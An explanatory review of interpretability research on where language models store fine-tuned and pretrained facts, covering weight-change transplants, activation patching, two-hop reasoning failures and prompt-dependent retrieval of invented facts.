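*W*(transplant) = *W*(new cities) + *W*(facts, then implications) − *W*(facts).

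If the difference contains the link from Tokyo to the tiger, the combined model should give the tiger to anyone whose city is now Tokyo. If it contains only memorised pairs of people and animals, the model should give everyone their old animal. As a control, they added the change from training on the implications alone.

| Model | Animal that matches the new city | Animal from the original training | New city |
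|---|---|---|---|
| New cities only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the change learned after the facts | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| With the change learned without the facts | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The transplant improved the average rank of the matching animal from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 for the control. The control model reproduced the original animals, as expected if it had memorised them. Training on implications therefore produces something more general when the model already knows the underlying facts. The transplant also improved the rank of the original animals to 3.30, so it contained some memorised pairs too.

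Feng and colleagues had less success showing which components had changed. They scored components on how much they carried the transplanted change and on how much they later acted downstream for new people. One score explained only about 10% of the variation in the other across MLPs, and 7% across attention heads. The transplant is good evidence that the weight change contains a reusable link, but not that the link is in any particular layer.

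The inferences also depend on the learning rate. OLMo-7b learned the facts equally well at rates of 0.000003 and 0.00001, but ranked their implications clearly worse at the higher rate. In repeated runs of the transplant, the matching animal had an average rank of 1.7 at 0.000003 and 3.6 at 0.00001. Lowering the rate to 0.000001 did not help, as the average rank was 5.2. A model can therefore recall a new fact perfectly and still be unable to use it, which also happens with more realistic facts.

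Feng and colleagues repeated the two-hop, data-order and transplant tests on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, and found the same effects, but weaker, in all three. With the best of 16 combinations of learning rate and training length, the transplant gave the matching animal an average rank of 1.5 in OLMo, 3.7 in Llama, 4.6 in Qwen and 5.2 in Gemma. In those runs, only OLMo ranked the matching animal above the memorised one. The researchers located the facts and froze layers only in OLMo, so the evidence for separate lower and upper copies comes from 40 facts in one model.

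The experiments on animals fit Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a model develops its recall circuit before it learns individual facts. In both cases, a fine-tuned fact depends on components that formed earlier. Facts learned late in pretraining must depend on them too, so the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning matters less than it might seem.

### Redundancy in pretrained facts

Studies before Feng and colleagues' also reported that a model can produce one answer in several ways, in their case for pretrained facts, but they often measured something other than spare copies of a fact.

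In the Pythia 2.8B model studied in *Summing Up the Facts*, MLPs at the last position add to the weak contributions of the attention heads, and only the sum reliably produces the right answer. The paper illustrates this with a network that recognises multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, which means yes, and −0.5 for 8, which means no. Both circuits support the same answer, but if either stops working, the network no longer recognises 12. The paper's definition of additive recall excludes components that do identical work.

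A year earlier, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found that a model can compensate for damage while it is running. They tested a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output from other prompts and measured how much every later layer contributed to the answer. When they disabled an attention layer, a later one often contributed more. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, such changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

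Part of this self-repair requires no second source for the answer. Late MLPs normally reduce the score of the leading answer, and they reduce it less when an attention layer stops promoting that answer. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points and a later MLP subtracts 4 in response. Without the attention layer, the MLP subtracts nothing, so the answer loses 6 points instead of 10. The model has recovered 40% of the loss without retrieving the fact from anywhere else. When McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention in layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs in this way.

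Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern was absent in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and visible after 21%, so it develops during pretraining. Removing a layer may therefore do less damage than the layer's output would suggest, because the next layer would have reversed some of that output. The study did not test individual facts, but this correction could affect pretrained and fine-tuned facts alike.

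Benchmark averages are also hard to interpret. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) zeroed one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The most damaging removals reduced performance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by only 10% to 30%, compared with 60% to 80% on mathematical problems. The smaller drop on TriviaQA could mean that the models store each fact in many layers, or that they store each fact in a single layer but different facts in different layers, so that removing any one layer lowers the average only slightly.

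Other researchers looked for spare copies more directly. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported finding separate sets of neurons for the same fact, and that the model needed at least one set to be active to recall it. Each set could also help store other facts. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extended the idea from pairs of neurons to larger groups. If the neurons do store the facts, this would be redundant storage in the strict sense. *Darkness Visible* gives a reason to doubt that they do, since an earlier method for finding knowledge neurons selected largely the same ones for unrelated facts.

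*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* instead searched for sets of layers, or routes, that could retrieve a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers passed Merkel's name through a chosen set of layers and gave the skipped layers the vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough. They first found the shortest route the search allowed, which in Llama 3.1 8B ended around layer 5 on average. They then let the search continue into later layers and found a different route, ending around layer 14, for 80.1% of 2,000 facts. In Qwen3 8B, the figure was 82.7%.

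A second route may share layers with the first and could retrieve the fact from the same weights, so it is not necessarily a second copy. According to the study, models also may not use the deeper routes in normal operation. But the study's search could easily miss routes, so there may be more than it found.

The closest parallel to the residents and mayors is *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026), which tested whether a model uses the same components to answer different kinds of question about one pretrained fact, such as open, multiple-choice and two-hop questions. For each fact and kind of question, the researchers trained a mask that switched off a small set of neurons and attention heads. The training rewarded masks that damaged the target answer but preserved answers about other facts and answers to other questions about the same fact.

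They found such sets in four OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. For the official languages of countries, switching off a set in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lowered accuracy on the target questions by 29% to 89%, but changed the other results by at most 8%. Across the models and datasets tested, the sets for two-hop questions with the fact in second place were the easiest to remove without affecting anything else. This resembles the separate upper-layer copy of the mayor facts. Models therefore also seem to store pretrained facts partly separately for different uses, though the search was designed to find separable sets and may exaggerate how separate the storage normally is.

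Elhelo and colleagues also showed that a model can sometimes reach a fact through components it usually uses for other kinds of questions. In Gemma 2 9B, removing one set of components lowered accuracy on the countries of landmarks by 20% to 72%, depending on the kind of question, when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Separate sets can thus sometimes act as backups, even if the model doesn't use them interchangeably when it answers directly.

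### Whether pretrained facts have more copies

Studies that bear on whether models hold more copies of pretrained facts than of fine-tuned ones count different things. People often assume that pretrained facts have more copies. This is plausible, because a well-known fact occurs many times in pretraining, in many kinds of text and with many of its implications, while a fine-tuned fact may occur in a few similar sentences.

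| Study | Facts | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Blocks of layers whose changes are enough for recall | Lower block enough for both kinds of fact, upper block nearly enough for mayors |
| *Factual Retrieval in LLMs* | Pretrained | Sets of layers that are enough to process the name | A second set for about 80% of facts |
| Elhelo and colleagues | Pretrained | Sets of neurons and heads that serve one kind of question | Largely separate sets for different questions |
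| McGrath and colleagues | Pretrained | Share of the lost score that later layers restore | About 70% in the middle layers |

No study appears to have counted the copies of pretrained and fine-tuned facts on the same scale, so the claim remains untested. Elhelo and colleagues say they did not measure how many sets of components encode each fact. For the invented residents and mayors, fine-tuning on a single sentence, repeated eight times, was enough to spread a fact over lower and upper layers. This weakens the argument for the claim, because a fact evidently doesn't need a long and varied history in the training data to spread this way.

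The layer-resetting test wouldn't work for pretrained facts, because resetting a layer to its state before pretraining would destroy far more than one fact. Searching for alternative routes or separate sets of neurons would work for both pretrained and fine-tuned facts in a single fine-tuned model. Researchers would have to match the facts by how confidently the model recalls them, since strong memories can survive more damage than weak ones. Suppose two components each add 5 points to a pretrained answer, two others each add 3 points to a fine-tuned answer, and the best wrong answer has 4 points in both cases. Removing one component from each leaves the pretrained answer ahead, 5 to 4, and the fine-tuned answer behind, 3 to 4, even though both facts had two components.

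## Gene and drug facts: recited correctly but not used in reasoning

In the test with invented residents and mayors, OLMo had to combine one new fact with an old one, and the right answer only had to outrank 19 others. Dai and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned models on real biomedical facts that the models had not known, asked questions that required combining two of those facts, and accepted only exact answers. The models recited nearly every fact but got most of the two-fact questions wrong. Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap. They attribute it to fine-tuning first putting new facts in layers that are good enough for recitation but that the model's reasoning does not draw on.

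### Two ways to combine facts

The facts come from STaRK-Prime, a database of links between genes, drugs, diseases and parts of the body. Before training, six Qwen and Llama models answered fewer than 5% of a sample of 1,000 questions about these facts. In the *chaining* task, a model learns the answers to "Which protein is expressed in embryo?" (IGFBP3) and "Which drug targets the protein IGFBP3?" (mecasermin). The test question is which drug targets the protein expressed in the embryo. In the *intersection* task, the model learns that exposure to trifluralin is linked to glioma and also to hypothyroidism, along with distracting facts such as a gene associated with glioma. It then has to name the exposure linked to both diseases.

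In the main experiments, the researchers trained each model on 1,000 facts for 50 epochs. They used LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices of every layer, so the facts could go into any layer. Qwen2.5-7B then recited 99.6% of the facts and correctly answered 77.4% of the intersection questions, but only 12.4% of the chaining questions. The intersection questions are easier than they look, because the answer to one of the training questions often answers the combined question too, so a model can ignore one disease and still be right. On chaining, the six models scored between 7.8% and 18.2%, and larger models did only slightly better. The number of facts made little difference once there were at least 100. A model trained on ten facts scored higher, but it answered only five chaining questions and got two right.

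In a second set of runs, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on the facts behind a single question, to see when it memorised the facts and when it learned to chain them. With LoRA, the model learned to chain the facts in about a third of the runs, about five or six epochs after memorising them. Full fine-tuning raised the success rate to about 60% in two Qwen models but left it at about 30% in two Llama models. These higher rates don't necessarily mean better reasoning, because a model trained for 30 epochs on only two answers can get the chaining question right by favouring one of them.

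### Moving a vector to another layer

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call self-patching. They run the model on a question and save the residual-stream vector at the entity, here "embryo", after some source layer *s*. They then run the same question again and overwrite the vector at the same tokens after a target layer *t*:

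*h*(*t*) ← *h*(*s*).

The run then continues from there. The researchers repeat this for every pair of layers, or 1,296 pairs in the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B. When *s* and *t* are the same layer, nothing changes.

Suppose layer 24 is the first to add IGFBP3 to the vector at "embryo", but the MLP of layer 15 stores the link from IGFBP3 to mecasermin. In a normal run, IGFBP3 appears nine layers too late for layer 15 to use it. Copying the vector from layer 24 into layer 12 lets layer 15 receive IGFBP3 in its input.

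As a control, the researchers inserted the vector from an unrelated question. They also tested whether the model could chain the facts when prompted to write out its steps.

| Share of chaining questions answered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Steps written out | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| Vector from an unrelated question | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
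| Entity's own vector, best pair of layers | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

In the last row, a question counts as rescued if any pair of layers produces the right answer. Only someone who already knows the answer can pick that pair, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of a usable method. Dai and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound.

The control is also too lenient. It copies the unrelated vector only into the layer it came from, which gives 36 attempts in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 1,296 for the entity's own vector. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 36 attempts would rescue 3.5% of the questions and 1,296 would rescue 73%. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so real attempts are far from independent and luck must contribute much less. But a fair control would also copy the unrelated vector between all pairs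 of layers.

Other results make it unlikely that luck explains most of the gain. On about 500 Qwen2.5-7B runs that had memorised their facts but never learned to chain them, patching at the entity rescued 64% of the questions, while patching at a random position rescued 14%. The researchers also inserted the vector from the simple training question ("Which protein is expressed in embryo?") into the chaining question. Mostly the same pairs of layers worked, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.80. The simple question does not mention drugs, so its vector can supply the protein but no information about what the longer question asks.

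In one version of the study, the researchers also tested two pairs of layers, the same two for every question, and reported 40.9% on chaining for Qwen2.5-7B. That removes most of the search, although they had chosen the pairs by looking at which ones worked.

### Useful vectors and storage sites

The most effective patches took vectors from either the early or the late layers and put them into the middle of the network. Patching into the last layers never helped, probably because the last position had already collected what it needed from the entity. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced 100 two-hop questions through the 36-layer GPT-2 Large and also found a group of important MLPs in the middle, in layers 17 to 22, which it tentatively links to combining the facts.

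Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores the facts in early and late layers, rather than in the middle layers that do the reasoning. It is easy to understand why patching in a vector from a late layer works, because that vector contains more information and the patch gives the model extra layers to process it. They find it more surprising that vectors from early layers also work. If a vector from near the bottom can skip several layers and still lead to the right answer, the problem can't just be that the information arrives too late.

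However, self-patching moves vectors, so it gives only indirect evidence for a claim about weights. A late vector can help without showing much about which layer's weights encode the fact. An early vector is more informative, because only the layers below it can have contributed. But moving it to a later layer could also help by erasing something the layers in between wrote at the entity, such as a wrong association. The evidence for the early cluster is also less consistent. In a detailed map for Qwen2.5-3B, most of the gains came from late vectors moved to earlier layers.

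In the training runs on single questions, these vectors had often appeared by the time the model first memorised the facts. Among the Llama-3.1-8B runs that eventually learned to chain, 73% already had a pair of layers where patching fully restored the answer at that point, while the model could answer without patching in 12%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 63% and 5%. Over the following epochs, more pairs worked, until the model needed no patch. Runs that never learned to chain also developed working pairs, but the number stopped growing. Dai and colleagues suggest that training stalls there because a model that recites every fact perfectly makes almost no errors, which leaves almost nothing to drive further changes.

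### Training the middle layers to match later ones

If useful information sits in later layers, training could try to move it earlier. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss:

*total loss* = *loss on the answers* + *λ* × *D*.

*D* measures the distance between the entity's vector halfway up the network (layer 18 in Qwen2.5-3B) and its vector three quarters of the way up (layer 27). Training treats the later vector as a fixed target, so the penalty pulls the middle vector toward it, and *λ* sets the strength of the pull. This technique, layer-wise self-distillation, uses only the single-fact training questions. The researchers tested the trained models without patching.

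| Model | Chaining, ordinary fine-tuning | Chaining, *λ* = 1 | Facts recited, *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% | 98.2% |

Chaining improved in all 12 comparisons, with three random seeds for each of the four models. This is better evidence than the patching scores, since nobody chose a layer for each question. But the gains are modest, at about a fifth of those expected from patching in the Qwen models and a tenth or less in the Llama models.

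As intended, the penalty brought the two vectors closer together. On the chaining questions, which the models never saw in training, the squared distance between them, relative to the size of the later vector, fell from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001. If the main obstacle were that the middle layers lacked what the later vector contains, removing almost all of the difference should have helped more. It may not have because the layers that produce the later vector are also learning, so training can close the distance by changing what that vector contains.

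Tests of other layers, all on Qwen2.5-3B, further complicate the explanation. Pulling layer 11 toward layer 18 raised chaining from 10.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. The second result fits the early cluster of sources, but it could also mean that keeping the entity's vector similar across layers helps generally. The choice of layer mattered, though, since pulling layer 18 toward layer 9 reduced chaining to 1.7% and recitation to 26.1%. Pulling layer 11 toward layer 18 had no effect when applied to the tokens just before the entity instead of the entity itself.

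### Pretrained facts fail in the same way

Dai and colleagues patched only facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning. To support the claim that these differ from pretrained facts, they would also have to show that patching doesn't help with pretrained facts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues had already found in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) that it does help with them.

The researchers studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must connect the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, who links the two facts, is the *bridge entity*. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". For the experiments on failures, they then selected questions where the model knew both facts but could not combine them.

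Their method, back-patching, copies a vector from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position, then continues the run. They applied it either at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") or at the last position.

| Model | Failed questions tested | Rescued by patching the entity | Rescued by patching the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
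| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

The closest comparison is between Llama 3 8B here and Llama-3.1-8B in the biomedical study. Self-patching raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 18.2% to 45.8%, rescuing about 34% of its failures. In Llama 3 8B, patching pretrained facts at the same position rescued 38.8%. Across all six models, self-patching rescued between 24% and 48% of failures on the biomedical facts, and between 11% and 26% on a second set of facts about academic publications. Patching therefore works at least as well on pretrained facts as on fine-tuned ones. Both studies counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked, so luck may have raised both sets of figures.

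This removes much of the support for the idea that fine-tuned facts fail because fine-tuning in particular puts them in the wrong layers. Any two facts can be stored in layers whose order makes them hard to combine, whenever the model learned them. Fine-tuned facts could still have this problem more often. Biran and colleagues sampled successes and failures separately, so we can't tell from their figures how often chains of pretrained facts fail, and nobody seems to have compared pretrained and fine-tuned facts of equal difficulty.

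Biran and colleagues also checked whether the first reasoning step came later when the model failed. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal vector into a different prompt and has the model describe what the vector represents. In Llama 3 8B, they could first read the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step, at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The bridge entity appeared later in failures in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two, so a late first step can't be the only cause of failure.

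Models may not work through longer chains one step at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer to four-hop questions at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, before they could read the first bridge entity at the subject's name (layer 5.6). They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects among them. They found no inversion in two-hop questions, so the sequential account still fits the cases that matter here. An answer readable this early may also be a lucky association that the model has not yet derived from other facts.

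### Putting both facts in the right order

If the hypothesis about layers is right and order is the problem, training a model to store the first fact in lower layers than the second should fix it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

The experiment used 693 made-up pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), so the model could learn to chain facts. The other 243 served as the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model recalled the single facts and did well when it could write out the intermediate step. When it had to answer immediately, it performed at chance. Its loss on the right answers was about the same as its loss on answers shuffled between questions,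 so it did not favour the right city even slightly.

Balesni and colleagues point out that the order in which facts are stored can hardly explain such a complete failure by itself. If training placed facts at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the model should answer about half of the questions correctly. Storing facts in more than one place would make success even more likely.

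They then trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, and finally all layers on the combined questions. They ran this sequence twice to limit forgetting. The loss improved slightly but stayed close to chance. An additional training objective, which rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, didn't help either. The test is imperfect because training in stages weakened the model's recall of single facts, and the last stage could have moved facts out of their assigned layers. But it is the most direct test of the hypothesis, and the result counts against the hypothesis as a full explanation.

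The model did much better when only one of the two facts was new. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, models could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. This agrees with the experiments on residents and mayors, where one fact always came from pretraining and the choice of layers made a large difference. The biomedical chains and the chains about spouses each combine two new facts. The number of new facts in a chain may therefore matter more than where they are stored.

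The form of the intermediate result plausibly explains this. In training, the layers that store Hay's birthplace learn to respond to the vector that the network computes when it processes the word "Hay". The question about Russ's spouse doesn't contain that word. The first lookup instead produces a vector suited to predicting "Hay" as an answer, and the second lookup may not respond to that vector, even if it comes later in the network. For Python, pretraining had many chances to connect the two kinds of vector. On this view, storing a fact in the right layer is necessary for chaining but not sufficient.

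### Word association and usable facts

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) offer another explanation, that the training text determines what kind of knowledge the model acquires. The model can learn that certain words appear together (*co-occurrence statistics*) or learn the relation between the things the words stand for (a *factual association*). Either is enough to complete "The capital city of Andoria is" with "Copperton", and co-occurrence is easier to learn.

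The dataset contains 20 invented countries, each with an invented capital that is famous for a particular animal. The Narrative version states each fact directly in ten ways. The Referencing version states each fact indirectly. One of its passages assigns a colour to each of four cities, including green to Copperton, and ends by stating that the capital of Andoria is coloured in green. The other cities appear alongside Andoria just as often as Copperton does, so the model can't identify the capital by counting which words appear together. It has to match the colours, which change from passage to passage.

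To separate the two kinds of knowledge, Zhang and colleagues compared probabilities:

- comparison ratio = *p*(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / *p*(another city | the same prompt)
- negation ratio = *p*(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / *p*(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives Copperton a probability of 80% and another city 2%. The comparison ratio is 40, and the model seems to know the capital. If it also gives Copperton 80% after "is not", the negation ratio is 1, and the model has only learned which words go together. Models trained on the Narrative text had high comparison ratios but negation ratios near 1. Models trained on the Referencing text scored well above 1 on both.

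They also differed in what they could do with the facts. The table includes two variants of Narrative training that are relevant to the question of layers.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative text, all layers | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Narrative text, only the lowest third of the layers | 100% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Narrative text, upper two thirds reset, then trained again | 100% | 71.3% | 51.2% |
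| Referencing text, all layers | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

The multiple-choice scores need caution because two of the three Referencing templates are themselves multiple-choice questions. According to the paper's appendix, scores on this task are meaningless for a model trained on either of those two templates, and the paper does not make clear whether the reported models were. The researchers also chose each method's learning rate and training length by its multiple-choice score. The overlap in question format does not affect the two-hop result. A smaller effect appeared with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where the Referencing text raised multi-hop accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6%. However, the model could answer 81.3% of the single-fact questions in that dataset before training, so many of those facts were not new to it.

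The two-hop score of 92.5% is hard to reconcile with the failure in Balesni and colleagues' study, because both studies chained two new facts and required an immediate answer. But Zhang and colleagues taught 40 facts instead of more than a thousand, and put five solved examples before each test question. Even the Narrative model scored 38.8%. Still, changing the text had a far larger effect here than placing facts in the right layers did for the invented spouses.

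### Which layers hold which kind

To locate the two kinds of knowledge, Zhang and colleagues reset the fine-tuned layers to their pretrained weights one after another, once from the bottom up and once from the top down, and noted where performance collapsed. After Narrative training, simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third, as did the other reasoning tasks on which the model did well enough to test. After Referencing training, even simple questions depended on the lowest third. They conclude that the model stores co-occurrence statistics in the middle layers and factual associations in the lower ones.

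They argue that word association blocks the learning of anything better because training on the Narrative text soon reduces the loss to its minimum. To counter this, they reset the upper two thirds of the layers after training and trained the whole model on the same text again. This *active forgetting* raised two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. The gains on real facts were smaller, from 61.3% to 66.2% on the Wikipedia updates and from 30.9% to 33.0% on questions about Wikipedia articles.

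Training only the lower layers from the start did not help, although this also keeps word associations out of the upper layers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the lower layers can learn co-occurrence statistics if no other layers are being trained. So storing a fact in the lower third of the layers does not make it usable, because the layer is more a sign of what the model has learned than the cause.

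These layers differ from the ones in the biomedical study, partly because the two studies use different methods. Dai and colleagues find stranded facts in the early and late layers and reasoning in the middle, whereas Zhang and colleagues find usable facts in the early layers and rote knowledge in the middle. Resetting identifies the weights that a task depends on, while self-patching identifies the depth at which a vector is useful. A lower layer can write a fact into the residual stream for the middle layers to use, so usable facts in the lower weights are compatible with reasoning in the middle.

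The findings on rote knowledge are harder to reconcile. According to Dai and colleagues, facts that the model can only recite are often in very early or very late layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues trace them to changes in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence because they changed the weights, but they did so for only 40 facts. The training data may also matter, because the biomedical models learned from questions and answers and the others from statements.

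Zhang and colleagues' results also conflict with the experiment on invented mayors. In that experiment, the model needed the changes in its top eight layers to use a new fact as the second step of a chain. Zhang and colleagues found that two-hop questions depended on the lowest third of the layers, even though the second step was also a new fact. In both studies, though, simple recall after training on direct statements survived a reset of the upper layers.

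## Invented capitals: a stored fact that only some prompts retrieve

Zhang and colleagues found that their models could complete one sentence about a fact but still fail many other questions about it, and attributed this to a shallow kind of knowledge. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, suggest that in some such cases the model may have learned the fact but not how to retrieve it from that kind of prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning can't distinguish the two explanations because the model learns the fact and its wording at the same time. Jang and colleagues therefore taught the wording first, using other facts.

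### Two training histories, the same new facts

Most of the experiments used Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, two copies of the model learned 1,000 of the pairs. One copy was trained only on statements ("The capital of A is B"). The other was trained on each pair in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"). The amount of text was the same for both copies.

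In the second stage, both copies received the same training on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements and scattered through Wikipedia text. Each pair appeared about eleven times. The researchers then tested 300 of the new pairs with eight prompts, counting an answer as correct only if the output began with the right capital. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
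|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies recalled the new capitals almost perfectly in the trained phrasing and gave the right answers nearly the same probability. Yet the statement-only copy could not correctly complete the list entry "- Capital of X:" for any country. It also failed when tested only on whether it ranked the right capital first among all 2,000, so its failures were not just a matter of starting the reply with some other word. Quadrupling the second-stage training left the score at zero.

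The list prompt differs only by a dash from the label form, which the five-form copy was trained on in the first stage. The two prompts that share no pair of adjacent tokens with the first-stage forms, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved much less. The five-form copy had learned to answer only after a few particular wordings.

However, what the model learned in the first stage carried over to new facts, even when the first-stage facts were false or about something else. After first-stage training in which every country had another country's capital, the model completed 63.9% of the list prompts for the new facts. After training on currencies instead of capitals, it completed 90.0%. Presenting some of the new facts in the five forms during the second stage also helped. When 1% of them appeared in these forms, list recall for facts that appeared only as statements rose from zero to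 12.2%. It reached 38.1% at a 5% share and 74.4% at 20%. Rewording 5% of the facts as other statements instead raised recall to only 0.3%.

### The end of the prompt

For the statement-only copy, recall depended on the last few words before the answer. "- Capital of X is" retrieved 94.8% of the capitals, while the same prompt with a colon retrieved none. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt made little difference. Across sixteen prompts, average recall was 2% when only the last token matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four did. The word for the relation also mattered, and "The main city of X is" retrieved only 18.7%.

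This suggested that the cause was the vector at the last position, which Jang and colleagues call the context state. To test this with activation patching, they ran the statement-only copy on the list prompt and replaced the vector at the colon with the one the same copy had computed at "is" in "The capital of X is". Recall rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list prompt's vector into the statement prompt lowered recall from 99.7% to 2.3%.

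The inserted vector did not need to come from the same country, or even from a question about capitals:

| Source of the inserted vector | Recall, patched at layer 4 | Recall, patched at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement prompt, same country | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Statement prompt, different country | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| "The currency of X is" | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| "The population of X is" | 92.8% | 73.5% |
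| "The weather today is" | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A vector taken from another country's prompt can't supply this country's capital, so the model must still retrieve the capital in the layers after the patch. The inserted vector only puts the last position into a state that lets the model do this.

The early-layer results are less informative than they seem. Before the first layer, replacing the vector is the same as replacing the colon with "is", which already gives 94.8%. The weather prompt shows that much of the effect at layer 4 still comes from the final "is". At layer 6 the weather vector no longer works but the others mostly do, so the useful state there includes more than the identity of the last token.

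Patching at the country's name instead left recall at zero in every layer tested. This is expected in a left-to-right model, because the vector at the name can't depend on how the prompt ends. The failure therefore arises at the end of the prompt. But the null result doesn't show whether the vector at the name contained the capital, so it is compatible with both enrichment and late recall.

A single direction in the vector space accounts for most of the effect. The researchers subtracted the last-position vector for "The value of X:" from the one for "The value of X is", two prompts that don't mention capitals. Adding the difference to the list prompt's vector raised recall from 0.0% to 92.1%. A direction computed the same way from a model trained on birth years worked almost as well for capitals (91.0%).

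### Shifting the vector while the model learns

Those patches changed retrieval after the model had learned the facts. In the second half of the study, Jang and colleagues changed the vector only during learning. They started from the statement-only copy and trained it on the same new statements. At layer 4, they added a shift to the vector just before the answer in each training sentence:

*h* ← *h* + *d*, where *d* = (average vector for another prompt form) − (average vector for the statement form).

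They computed the averages on facts outside the test set. For each sentence, they chose the list, label or question at random as the other form, and sometimes left the vector unchanged. After training, they stopped adding the shift and tested the model with "The capital of X:", a prompt they had not used to compute any of the shifts.

| Model and facts | No shift in training | Random shift | Shift toward other forms |
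|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

Recall in the trained phrasing stayed above 99% in every condition. The model read the same sentences each time, so the difference must come from the state it was in when training changed its weights. However, the tested prompt resembles the prompts the shifts came from, since all of them end in a colon. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even a random shift closed almost half the gap, perhaps because any variation in the vector keeps the model from relying on one exact ending.

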